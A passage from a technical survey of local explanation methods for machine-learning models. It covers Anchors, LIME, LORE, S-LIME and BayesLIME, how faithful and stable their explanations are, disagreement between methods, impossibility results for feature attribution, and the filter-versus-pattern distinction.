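Blanc and colleagues prove that their algorithm finds short, precise rules for most instances if the model has short rules on average. The proof assumes binary features whose two values are equally likely. No efficient method is likely to always find the shortest rule, because even approximating that rule's length is intractable under standard assumptions.

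### Precision and coverage in practice

Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on three tables: incomes from the US census, rearrests after release from prison, and loans. They computed explanations on one set of people and applied them to another. For LIME, they simulated a naive reader who applies each explanation to everyone. They also simulated a careful reader who uses it only when the surrogate's probability passes a threshold, which they tuned until LIME was as precise as the anchors. The figures are percentages:

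| Data and model | Anchor precision | Naive LIME precision | Anchor coverage | Careful LIME coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Income, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Income, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
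| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Loans, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Loans, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Loans, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

The anchors came close to the 95% target or exceeded it in every case, including on people the search had never sampled. Their coverage was often low, and at equal precision LIME covered more people in five of the nine cases. But LIME's result depends on thresholds that Ribeiro and colleagues tuned on the test data. The right value ranged from 67% to 91%, and a real user would not know which one to apply. In a user study, people also predicted the model's output more precisely with anchors in most comparisons.

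Several anchors together can cover much more than one. For the boosted trees on the rearrest data, a single anchor covered 4.8% of people on average, but ten anchors chosen to overlap as little as possible covered about half. An earlier version of the method covered even more on models that behave simply over much of their input. In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) found two short rules that covered 65% of the census data, and two that covered 81% of a hospital readmissions dataset.

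### What anchors pick out in text

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023), in *A Sea of Words*, worked out which rules Anchors returns for simple models, as Garreau and von Luxburg had done for LIME's coefficients. They studied the default software for texts. The software replaces each word outside the rule with a placeholder half the time, whereas the method published in 2018 substitutes similar words. It also looks for the shortest rule that is precise enough, whereas the published method looks for the one with the highest coverage.

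When coverage is measured on the perturbed samples, the second change makes no difference, because the coin flips keep all k words of a rule with probability 1/2^k, whatever the words are. The change matters when coverage is measured on real texts. Lopardo and colleagues show a restaurant review whose anchor is "great", "not", "bad" and "fine". Its coverage on the perturbed samples is 1/16, but 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four words. A rule with four rare words would also have a coverage of 1/16 on the perturbed samples, but it might fit no other review.

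The placeholder sampling can also leave a word the model needs out of the explanation when that word is repeated, because it replaces each occurrence independently. For example, a model might call a review positive if it contains both "very" and "good". For "Food is very good!", the anchor correctly contains both words. If the review has "very" five times, a rule that fixes only "good" still leaves at least one "very" in 1 − 1/2⁵ = 97% of the samples. That is above the threshold, so the anchor omits "very". With four occurrences the figure is 94%, which is below the threshold, so the anchor includes "very". Lopardo and colleagues confirmed this change in 100 runs of the software. LIME avoids the problem because it removes all occurrences of a word together.

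For a linear model, Anchors adds words in order of the model's coefficient times the word's rarity in the collection, until the rule is precise enough. It never adds words that count against the label. The number of times a word occurs in the review affects LIME's coefficients but not this order. Lopardo and colleagues tested the prediction on a logistic model by measuring the overlap between the anchor and the words the theory ranks first, where 1 means identical lists. The overlap was 0.69 for restaurant reviews but only 0.35 for Yelp and 0.32 for film reviews.

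The poor matches came mainly from confident predictions. When the model gave the label a probability below 0.75, the overlaps rose to 0.82, 0.80 and 0.59. A confident prediction stays the same even when many words are removed, which means that many short rules are precise enough, and the software returns one of them more or less at random. The reader sees only that rule, with no sign that others would have worked equally well. The software can even include words that the model ignores, although Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search never would.

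Lopardo and colleagues found much the same results for neural networks when they replaced the linear coefficients with the network's gradient. For predictions below 0.75, the overlaps were between 0.68 and 0.83. Someone with access to the gradient could therefore approximate the anchor without a search.

### The cost of the search

The 2018 experiments took from a few seconds to a few minutes per explanation. Explaining large language models takes longer because each query is slow. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, measured an average of 513 seconds to explain one sentiment label from Llama 3 8B.

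The MAnchors method saves work by reusing earlier searches. Whenever it explains an input from scratch, it stores an unfinished rule with a precision of about 0.8, which is still general enough to be useful for other inputs. For a new input, MAnchors finds the most similar stored input, takes its rule, and replaces each condition with the closest feature of the new input. For example, a rule containing "best" might become one containing "nice". The ordinary search then continues from that rule until its precision reaches 0.95.

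This cut the average time for Llama to 59 seconds, with 87% fewer samples. For smaller models, including random forests and an image classifier, MAnchors was 1.7 to 2.1 times as fast as Anchors. The final precision was almost the same, since every rule must still pass the threshold. But a poorly matched starting rule adds conditions that the search never removes. Llama's anchors grew from 4.3 to 5.4 words on average, and their coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09. With another language model, Gemma 2 2B, coverage on film reviews fell from 0.17 to 0.13. Yu and colleagues also set δ to 0.6, which by their definition requires only 40% confidence that a rule reaches the threshold. Both methods would need more samples with the original paper's δ of 0.05.

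Another way to save queries is to fit a surrogate first and read the rules from it. *ReasonX* (2026) does this with a decision tree and was 10 to 100 times faster than Anchors. Its rules were longer on average, and it returns no rule when the tree's confidence for the instance is too low.

### LORE: a rule and the changes that would flip it

An anchor gives a rejected loan applicant the conditions that led to the rejection, but not the changes that would have led to approval. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) proposed LORE, which provides both. LORE also fits a surrogate before extracting any rules.

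LORE creates its perturbed samples with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidates over several generations. It starts with copies of the instance x. In each generation it selects the fittest, swaps some feature values between pairs of them, and replaces other values at random. One run looks for neighbours with the same label as x, using the fitness

fitness(z) = [1 if y(z) = y(x)] + (1 − distance between x and z) − [1 if z = x]

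where the distance lies between 0 and 1, and a bracket counts as 0 if its condition fails. A close neighbour with the right label scores almost 2, while x itself scores only 1, so the population moves away from exact copies without going far. A second run rewards neighbours with the opposite label. Together they yield about 1,000 samples, half with each label, concentrated around the decision boundary.

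LORE then fits a decision tree to these samples. The path that x follows through the tree becomes the rule. Every path that ends in the opposite label is a possible counterfactual rule, a set of conditions under which the decision would change. LORE keeps the counterfactual rules with the fewest conditions that x fails.

Guidotti and colleagues give the example of a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 whom a bank refuses a loan. The tree yields this rule:

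age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income ≤ 900 → deny

Four other paths end in approval. Two of them require the applicant to meet two new conditions, so LORE discards them. The other two require only one:

age ≤ 25, job = clerk, income > 900 → grant

17 < age ≤ 25, job = other → grant

The applicant would get the loan with an income just over 900, or with a different kind of job. LORE treats these changes as equally small because it only counts the conditions, regardless of how hard they are to meet. It may also propose a change that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

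The changes flip the tree's label, but they may not flip the label given by the bank's model. In tests with three datasets and three kinds of model, the tree gave the instance itself the same label as the model 96% of the time. After LORE made the smallest change that flipped the tree's label, the two labels matched only 59% of the time on average. With four simpler ways of generating neighbours, they matched 35% to 50% of the time. An applicant who followed LORE's advice would therefore often be refused again. Querying the model once on each proposed change would catch these errors.

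Guidotti and colleagues also compared LORE's rules with those from Anchors. Average precision was similar, but LORE's rules covered more people. They were also more stable, possibly because LORE's tree sets its own cut-off points, while Anchors needs numerical features in fixed bins. Over ten runs on the same instance, the overlap between the features in the rules was 0.69 to 0.87 for LORE and 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchors, using two types of classifier, neural networks and support vector machines. However, LORE doesn't test its rule against a precision threshold on fresh samples, so it lacks the guarantee that Anchors provides.

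LORE and Anchors can give quite different reasons for the same decision. For one person in a German credit dataset, both methods produced a rule that included a "critical" credit history. LORE's rule also included the amount of credit, home ownership and the absence of other debtors, while Anchors added only a loan period of at most 18 months. Both rules may be nearly sufficient, because a prediction can have many sufficient rules.

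### Long rules near a decision boundary

Anchors are least useful for borderline cases. In one example from Ribeiro and colleagues, the model gave a man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000. Almost any change to his record flipped the label, so the anchor had to include nine of his 12 features, among them his age range, race, occupation and country. Such a rule is precise, but it applies to hardly anyone else and shows little except that the case was close. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a LIME explanation may be better here, since its weights at least show which features push the score up or down.

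A lower precision threshold would shorten the rule, but a larger share of the cases it covers would be exceptions. In the comparison in *ReasonX*, raising the threshold made anchors longer and reduced their coverage.

### Sufficient for which inputs?

A rule's precision depends on both the model and the samples. In the "not bad" example, each free word survived half the time. If the classifier stays the same but each free word survives 96% of the time, "bad" is nearly always present when the rule fixes "not", so "not" alone has a precision of 0.96 and passes as an anchor. At 98%, even the empty rule passes, with a precision of 0.961.

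Realistic sampling can also be hard. For tables, Anchors fixes the columns in the rule and copies the rest from a randomly chosen real row. This preserves the correlations among the copied columns but not their correlations with the fixed ones. A rule about 24-year-olds may therefore depend on the model's labels for 24-year-olds with the education and savings of someone aged 60. For images, the method pastes parts of another picture around the fixed patches, and the 2018 paper calls the results "admittedly bizarre".

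Researchers who work with formal logic have applied a stricter test, which a rule passes only if every possible input that satisfies it gets the same label. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) translates the model into logical formulas and uses a solver to search for counterexamples. Most of the anchors it checked had one. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) argues that the test is fair because the 2018 paper describes an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter". But the 2018 paper's formal definition allows exceptions in 5% of cases, so a rule with a counterexample can still be an anchor, even though it does not guarantee the label.

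The choice of inputs affects the results of this test too. In *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022), fewer than 20% of explanations passed for several pairs of method and model, including Anchors on boosted trees. The pass rate rose sharply when the solver searched only inputs that fit regularities found in the data, which excluded many counterexamples as impossible combinations of features.

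Because anchors allow exceptions, one may also predict "high income" and another "low income" for the same person. Ribeiro and colleagues considered such conflicts unlikely, but Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, reran the original experiments and found conflicting anchors in every one. They checked whether any possible input satisfies both rules, not how often a conflict would arise. Wherever two conflicting rules overlap, at least one is wrong. If both have a precision of 95% and a coverage of 10% on the same distribution, they can therefore overlap on at most 1% of inputs, though these could include the person who needs the explanation.

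*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves a related limit. Suppose someone knows only that a model is a decision tree of unknown depth and that a certain rule has a precision below 1. They can't rule out any combination of labels for a finite list of inputs, even inputs that satisfy the rule, because a deep enough tree can produce those labels and still give the rule its stated precision. The rule does carry information if the tree's depth has a known limit or if the precision is exactly 1. A precision of 95% therefore describes random draws from the sampling distribution, and applying it to a particular loan applicant requires assuming that the model is not too irregular.

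## Testing whether an explanation is faithful and stable

An anchor comes with an estimate of its precision, but a list of LIME weights does not, so anyone who wants to rely on the weights has to check the surrogate's fidelity and the explanation's stability. Fidelity is how closely the surrogate matches the model in the chosen neighbourhood. Stability is how little the explanation changes when LIME runs again on the same instance or on a nearly identical one.

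### How researchers score an explanation

The usual score for fidelity is the weighted R²:

R² = 1 − [Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²] / [Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − f̄)²]

Both sums run over the samples, and f̄ is the weighted average of the model's scores. An R² of 1 means the surrogate matches the model on every sample, and 0 means it does no better than a constant. Many studies leave out the weights, and some report the average size of the error instead of R². A surrogate can have a small average error and still have a low R². If the model's score stays between 0.98 and 0.99 throughout the neighbourhood, a constant surrogate of 0.985 is never off by more than 0.005, yet its R² is at most 0.

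R² also depends on the neighbourhood, even when the classifier stays the same. For the review "not bad", the best linear surrogate has an R² of 0.18 if all samples have equal weight, 0.43 if each removed word halves a sample's weight, and 0.99 if each removed word divides it by 100. This last, narrow kernel raises R² because it gives almost no weight to the empty text, where the surrogate's error is largest. R² therefore cannot fairly rank methods that each measure it on their own samples, as in the comparison of ABLE with LIME.

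*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* points out that LIME's software can also overfit, because it does not set samples aside for testing. With fewer samples than coefficients, a linear surrogate can usually match every score exactly, however irregular the model is. Testing on fresh samples exposes this problem, but if they are as artificial as LIME's 24-year-olds with doctorates, a good result is weak evidence that the surrogate matches the model on real inputs. Real records close to the instance would make a better test, but a table with many columns often contains very few of them.

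For stability across repeated runs, one common score compares the sets of features A and B that two runs select:

J(A, B) = (number of features in both sets) / (number of features in either set)

The Jaccard index of two feature lists is the number of features they share divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of five features that share four have an index of 4/6, or 0.67. The index ignores the order and signs of the features. Another score treats each explanation as a list of attributions and averages the cosine similarity over all pairs of runs. This score is 1 if the lists are proportional, so it does not change when every attribution in a list doubles.

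To compare explanations of neighbouring instances, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed a local Lipschitz estimate:

L(x) = the largest value of ‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖ for any x′ within a distance ε of x

Here E(x) is the list of attributions for x. A high value means that some tiny change in the input changes the explanation a lot. The value has no natural threshold, and halving all the attributions halves it. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses a milder score, called regularity, which is the average cosine similarity between the explanation of an instance and those of its two nearest neighbours in the data.

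A method that gave every loan applicant the same explanation would get a perfect score on all these measures of stability. Ordinary LIME is sometimes stable but inaccurate too. On the California housing data, its linear surrogate had a run-to-run similarity of 0.999 but an R² of only 0.297, so it returned nearly the same poor approximation every time. Explanations can also be stable across runs but much less stable across similar inputs. On the digits data, repeated explanations of the same image had a similarity of 0.98, while those of neighbouring images had only 0.65.

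None of these scores protects against deliberate deception, since people can construct models and explanations that mislead.

### Tests with a known answer

If a surrogate agrees with the model on samples, that is indirect evidence that the explanation identifies the right features. A more direct test is to apply LIME to a model that people can read and check whether LIME finds the features that model uses.

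In the original LIME paper, Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME could find the words a model had used, with 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained sparse logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words per review. LIME then drew 15,000 samples to explain each of the 400 test reviews in a dataset with a list of ten words. On average, it recovered over 90% of the words the model had used, for both types of model and both datasets. Baehrens and colleagues' method, which uses the gradient of a global imitation of the model, recovered far fewer. A greedy method that removed one word at a time did about as well as the gradient method on logistic regression but much worse on the trees, where removing a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

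The 90% figure is recall, the share of correct words found, so wrong words don't lower it. If the model used six words of a review, a list with those six and four irrelevant words still scores 100%. The test also ignores the sizes and signs of the weights. A model that depends on at most ten words is an easy case for a short linear surrogate, so the result doesn't carry over to a neural network.

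Ribeiro and colleagues ran a related test that works on models that nobody can read, including a random forest with 1,000 trees. They marked a random quarter of the features as untrustworthy and checked whether removing them from a review changed the model's prediction. LIME's surrogate predicted these changes better than three other methods did. This tests the surrogate's predictions rather than its list of features.

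Testing LIME on data where the features that determine the label are known can also reveal that it is describing the wrong neighbourhood. In *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?*, Zhang, Song and colleagues (2019) generated data with eight features and used a decision tree to divide it into six regions, each with a different set of three features meant to determine the label. The labelling rule as printed would give every point the same label, so the experiment presumably used a variant of it. They trained a random forest on the data and ran LIME 100 times on one point from each region.

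LIME tended to pick the three features that divided the data into regions, and in several regions these masked the features that mattered locally. When Zhang and colleagues drew samples ten times closer to a data point in one of those regions, LIME found the three local features. The correct features are defined by the process that generated the data, and the forest may not have learned them everywhere. It had evidently learned them near this data point, because LIME found them with closer sampling.

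The most accurate explanation method is not always the most stable. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) compared three methods on logistic regression and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier. LIME's explanations were the most accurate of the three but also the least stable.

More recent comparisons, including the 2025 tests of HF-LIME and ABLE and the 2026 test of neural decision trees, have mostly relied on fidelity and stability scores instead of known answers. Benchmarks with planted suppressor variables do have a known answer, but it covers which features carry information about the target, not which ones the model uses.

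### Three sources of instability

Knab and colleagues note that people who get an unstable explanation can't tell whether the instability comes from the random sampling, the choice of neighbourhood or the model itself. Drawing more samples helps only when the cause is random sampling.

Random sampling can have a large effect on an explanation. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, trained a random forest to recognise malignant breast tumours from 30 measurements and explained one prediction 100 times, using 1,000 samples each time. Only three features appeared in the top five every time, and their order varied. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (2019) points out that LIME adds more randomness with tabular data because it draws a random value inside each bin. This doesn't happen with text and images, where a list of zeros and ones fully determines which words or patches remain.

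Two analysts who choose different kernel widths can get different explanations even with unlimited samples, just as the coefficient of "bad" changed sign when the width changed. Chance also affects the explanation more when the kernel is narrow, because LIME then needs more samples. Tan and colleagues prove a worst-case bound in which halving the width from 1 to 0.5 multiplies the number of samples by about 160,000, although far fewer than the bound requires are usually enough.

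Finally, the model itself may behave differently at neighbouring points. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used LIME and Kernel SHAP to explain two classifiers on data with two features. The explanations barely changed from point to point for a linear classifier, but varied considerably between close neighbours for a small neural network. In another test, the researchers added slight noise to images of handwritten digits. The network's confidence hardly changed, but the explanations did, and LIME's changed dramatically.

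Part of that change may come from LIME's own random sampling. If LIME's explanations from two runs on the same image differ by 0.05, comparing two images at a distance of 0.01 gives a Lipschitz estimate of 5 even when the model treats both identically. The estimate therefore reflects both the model's roughness and LIME's noise, unless LIME uses enough samples to make its noise negligible.

Two theoretical results connect the stability of explanations to the smoothness of the model. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) analyses C-LIME, a version of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the instance's values. Its explanation changes by at most M/(2σ) per unit of distance between instances, where M is the steepest slope of the model and σ is the size of the noise. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction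 Functions* (2022) proves a similar result for Shapley values. If the model's score changes by at most L per unit of Euclidean distance, the attributions change by at most 2√d · L per unit, where d is the number of features.

Whether an explanation should be more stable than the model it explains is debatable, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola argue that it depends on the explanation's purpose. A developer looking for faults needs to see every influence on the prediction, including erratic ones, and smoothing the explanation would hide those faults. Someone using the model to learn about a disease needs the features that matter consistently, and would be distracted by an explanation that follows every fluctuation in the model's output.

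### S-LIME: sampling until the ranking settles

Zhou and colleagues' method, S-LIME, determines how many samples an explanation needs. The next feature to enter the surrogate on the Lasso path is the one most correlated with the current surrogate's errors. With few samples, the wrong feature may have the highest correlation by chance.

S-LIME therefore tests whether the leader would probably still lead in a new run. Let c₁ and c₂ be the estimated correlations of the two best candidates, n the number of samples, and v the variance of a single sample's contribution to the difference between them. S-LIME accepts the leader if

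c₁ − c₂ > Z · √(2v/n)

where Z is 1.645 for a 5% risk of error. The factor 2 is there because both the current run and the imagined new one are subject to chance. If the gap is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples would make it significant, draws them and starts again. For example, if the gap is only 0.5 times the square root, it needs (1.645/0.5)² ≈ 10.8 times as many samples, so 1,000 become about 10,800.

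Two features with exactly equal effects would keep this going forever, so S-LIME has a maximum number of samples. Zhou and colleagues tested it on the tumour data and on a recurrent neural network that predicts sepsis from 24 hours of hospital records, with 600 features per patient. The table gives the average Jaccard index between 20 runs for one tumour and one patient:

| Length of the list | Tumour, LIME | Tumour, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
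|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

When each list contains only one feature, the index is the share of pairs of runs that agree on the top feature. If two doctors had each run LIME on the same sepsis warning, they would have got the same top feature only 37% of the time.

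The comparison is biased in favour of S-LIME, which could use up to 10,000 samples for the tumour and 100,000 for the patient, while LIME always used 1,000. LIME would also be more stable with more samples. S-LIME's advantage is that it determines when to stop sampling.

A stable list of features can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues also explained a formula with five features at a point where the true slopes are 10.9, 11.3, 18, 5.2 and 5. The third feature should therefore rank highest, then the second, then the first, but the paper lists the first ahead of the second. Its results would not have revealed the mistake, because they measure only whether 20 runs agree with each other.

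Zhou and colleagues say that S-LIME controls the randomness of sampling, but not the choice of kernel width or the variability of the model. They also warn that a linear surrogate with a few features may not suit a recurrent network.

### BayesLIME: an interval for each weight

S-LIME returns a settled ranking without showing how certain each weight is. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, proposed BayesLIME, which gives every weight a range of plausible values. It treats the model's score for each sample as the surrogate's prediction plus a random error:

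f(z) = g(z′) + error, where the error has variance s²/π_x(z)

Samples close to the instance have a large π_x, so BayesLIME assumes small errors there and allows larger ones further away. It starts from very weak assumptions about the weights and s², and updates them with the samples to get a distribution for each weight. From this distribution it computes a 95% credible interval, which contains the weight with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. The centre of the interval is the weight LIME would give for the same samples.

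The intervals show when a ranking is not yet reliable. In one example about a criminal defendant, the intervals for the leading features still overlapped after 100 samples, so it was unclear which feature mattered most. By 2,000 samples they had separated. BayesLIME can also estimate how many more samples it needs to reach a chosen interval width. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many samples in total. For images of the digit 4, the number of samples needed ranged from 200 to 20,000, depending on the image and the certainty required.

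Another option, focused sampling, queries the model where the surrogate's prediction is least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, the explanation settled after a few hundred queries, while random sampling took more than 1,000. Slack and colleagues report that their methods were on average 53% more stable for neighbouring instances than LIME and Kernel SHAP. Since the intervals don't change the weights, the improvement must come mainly from focused sampling.

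Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by computing them from 100 samples and counting how often they contained the true weight. BayesLIME's intervals contained it between 91.4% and 97.2% of the time across 13 datasets and image classes, close to the intended 95%. But the "true" weight came from the same regression, with the same kernel, fitted to 10,000 samples. The test therefore confirms that the intervals predict the weight LIME would give with many more samples, but it doesn't check whether that weight is faithful to the classifier.

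Suppose BayesLIME draws 10,000 variants of the review "not bad", flipping a coin for each word to decide whether to remove it. If each removal halves a sample's weight, the interval for "bad" runs from about 0.12 to 0.14. If all samples count equally, it runs from about −0.06 to −0.04. Both intervals are narrow and exclude zero, but they have opposite signs. Drawing more samples would narrow both intervals but not bring them closer together.

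Besides the intervals, BayesLIME estimates the size of the error term, which serves as a warning sign of a poor linear fit. As the number of samples grows, the intervals shrink toward zero, but the error term approaches the mismatch between the linear surrogate and the model. For "not bad" this mismatch is large under either weighting. A narrow interval with a large error means that BayesLIME has precisely estimated the best linear approximation to a nonlinear model.

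### How often methods disagree

Different explanation methods often contradict each other, as they should if the choice of neighbourhood can reverse a sign. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One of them described a loan refusal where a past bankruptcy contributed to the refusal according to one method and weighed against it according to another.

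The interviewees cared little about differences in the numbers, because the methods use different scales. They looked at which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into several scores. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement counts only shared features in the same position, and signed rank agreement also requires the same sign.

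"The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning" compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods, using enough samples to keep chance differences small, so the disagreements reflect the methods themselves. For a neural network that sorted news articles by topic, the comparison covered each method's top 11 words, about a quarter of a typical text. Most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1, meaning that they placed fewer than a tenth of those words in the same position.

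That figure overstates the disagreement, because two lists can share ten of 11 words and still have a rank agreement of zero if one is the other shifted down by one place. Feature agreement, the share of features two lists have in common, is more informative. It reached 0.61 for one pair of gradient methods, against about 0.25 for random lists. But it can overstate agreement when there are few features. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants with seven features, Krishna and colleagues compared the top five, and two random lists of five out of seven have a feature agreement of 0.71 on average.

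Agreement between explanation methods also depends on how the input is divided into features. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a signed rank agreement of 0.82. When two gradient methods ranked single pixels instead, the correlation between their rankings was 0.001. These methods were Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of the input. Disagreement tended to be stronger for neural networks than for logistic regression, as one would expect if the local approximation of a curved model depends on the neighbourhood used.

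*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods agree on it. This removes a practical nuisance, but it changes the model, and two methods that agree can still make the same mistake.

### Eight methods, different neighbourhoods

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* offers a reason for the disagreement. It shows that eight popular methods all solve the same problem, which is to find the simple model g with the smallest expected loss over random changes to the instance. They differ in how they change the instance and in whether g has to match the model's scores or its slopes:

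| Method | How it changes the instance | What g has to match |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Adds Gaussian noise | Slopes |
| C-LIME | Adds Gaussian noise | Scores |
| Gradient × Input | Multiplies all values by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies all values by a random factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Occlusion | Removes one part at a time | Scores |
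| LIME | Removes random parts, weighted by LIME's kernel | Scores |
| Kernel SHAP | Removes random parts, weighted by the Shapley kernel | Scores |

Two of these methods can disagree without either being wrong. For the linear model f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 5, methods that add noise return the coefficients, 2 and 1, and rank the first feature higher. Methods that multiply or remove values return the products of each coefficient and its feature's value, 2 and 5, and rank the second feature higher. The coefficients show how much the output changes if a feature changes by one unit, and the products show how much it changes if the feature drops to zero. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* recommends the methods that add noise for continuous data because they recover the model's coefficients. That is a sensible check, but a user who wants to know the effect of removing a feature needs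 the products.

The same work proves what it calls a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest maximum error that any simple model of the chosen kind can achieve over all inputs. Then for every explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood in which its maximum error is at least d. For "not bad", d is 0.275, because every linear surrogate is off by at least that much on one of the four variants. The proof constructs the second neighbourhood around an input where the explanation fails, so it may not be a neighbourhood anyone cares about. If the black-box model is itself linear, d is zero for linear surrogates, so the theorem doesn't imply any error.

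The choice of neighbourhood also affects test results. In one experiment, researchers used a neural network that predicted life expectancy from 20 features of a country, and altered the features that each explanation method ranked as least important. If the ranking is good, these changes should barely affect the prediction. When the researchers replaced the features with zero, methods that remove or multiply values, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, did best. When they added noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best. A benchmark that uses only one kind of alteration will therefore favour methods that use the same kind.

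### What attributions cannot reveal

A user may accept that Kernel SHAP has its own neighbourhood and still hope to learn from it whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this hope is unfounded in general. Their result covers every attribution method with two properties:

- It is complete, meaning that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's score for the instance and its average score over a set of baseline inputs.
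- It is linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

Shapley values and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who sees only the attributions and has to decide between two descriptions of the model near the instance, such as "the score rises with income" and "the score falls with income". For each description, they measure the user's worst-case success rate when that description is true. Guessing at random gives two rates that add up to 1, and no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a higher total.

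A model with one feature, income, illustrates why. Suppose the baseline has an income of 0 and a score of 0.5, and the applicant has an income of 1 and a score of 0.8. Completeness fixes the attribution of income at 0.3. The score may climb steadily from 0.5 through 0.8 and beyond, or it may peak at 0.9 at an income of 0.9 and be falling at the applicant's income. The attribution is 0.3 in both cases, although a pay increase would raise the applicant's score in the first case and lower it in the second. Similarly, a feature with an attribution of zero can still strongly affect the score nearby. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values close to zero as proof that certain entry criteria made no difference to the outcome.

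The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the interval the question is about, and one distant training example is enough to ensure this. It also assumes that the set of possible models is rich enough to include functions that bend in many places, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. For models known to be linear, the theorem fails and the attributions are enough to answer the question.

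The theorem does not cover LIME, because Bilodeau and colleagues class it with the gradient as a local approximation. The gradient correctly shows whether the score rises or falls for very small changes to the input. This is less reassuring about LIME than it may seem, because its default explanations of table rows are not very local.

The theorem considers the worst case over all models in a class, and a network trained on real data may behave much more regularly. Bilodeau and colleagues partly address this objection by reporting that the methods also fail on average over random polynomial models and in experiments on eight datasets. They accept that stronger assumptions about training or data could make the methods reliable, but someone would then have to state and justify those assumptions.

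*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* works out what such assumptions could look like. Under its test, the same as for anchors, an explanation is informative if it rules out some pattern of labels on other inputs that the prediction alone would allow. Even gradients fail this test when the model could be any differentiable function, and Shapley values fail it when the model could be any decision tree. Both become informative once the model is known to be simple enough. For example, suppose the slope at the instance is 2 and changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. Then the score must stay above its present value if the input increases by less than 4. Without the limit on how fast the slope changes, the score could fall below that value after an arbitrarily small increase.

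According to the same work, uninformative explanations may still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs, where someone can check each suggestion afterwards, but they are dangerous in legal and safety-critical settings, where people act on the explanation itself.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, an analyst can test whether a higher income would help this applicant by raising the income in several steps and recording the score each time. This takes a few queries and no surrogate. The method requires many queries only when the question involves many features changing together, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features.

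## Explaining what the model does and explaining what it detects

Changing one feature at a time and querying the model shows how the score responds to each feature, but not which features carry the information behind the score. A feature can affect the score without carrying that information, even in a perfect linear model with only two features.

### A model that subtracts noise

Suppose a disease raises blood pressure, and so does age, but the disease is equally common at every age. Let y be the disease's effect on a patient's blood pressure and ε the effect of age, both measured from the average. A model receives two features and has to recover y:

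x₁ = y + ε (blood pressure)

x₂ = ε (the part of blood pressure that age accounts for)

The best model is f(x) = x₁ − x₂, which removes the effect of age and returns y exactly. Its weights are w = (1, −1).

Kindermans and colleagues use this model as their main example, following a 2014 brain-imaging paper by Stefan Haufe and others. The medical version comes from Haufe and colleagues. Kindermans and colleagues call the weights w the filter, because they extract y from the data. The signal is the component of the input that carries information about y, here (y, 0). The distractor is the remaining component, (ε, ε), which the model has to cancel. The pattern, a, is the direction in which the input moves when y changes:

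a = Cov(x, y) / Var(y)

Covariance, written Cov, measures how strongly two quantities vary together. Because y and ε are independent, Cov(x₁, y) equals Var(y) and Cov(x₂, y) is zero, so a = (1, 0).

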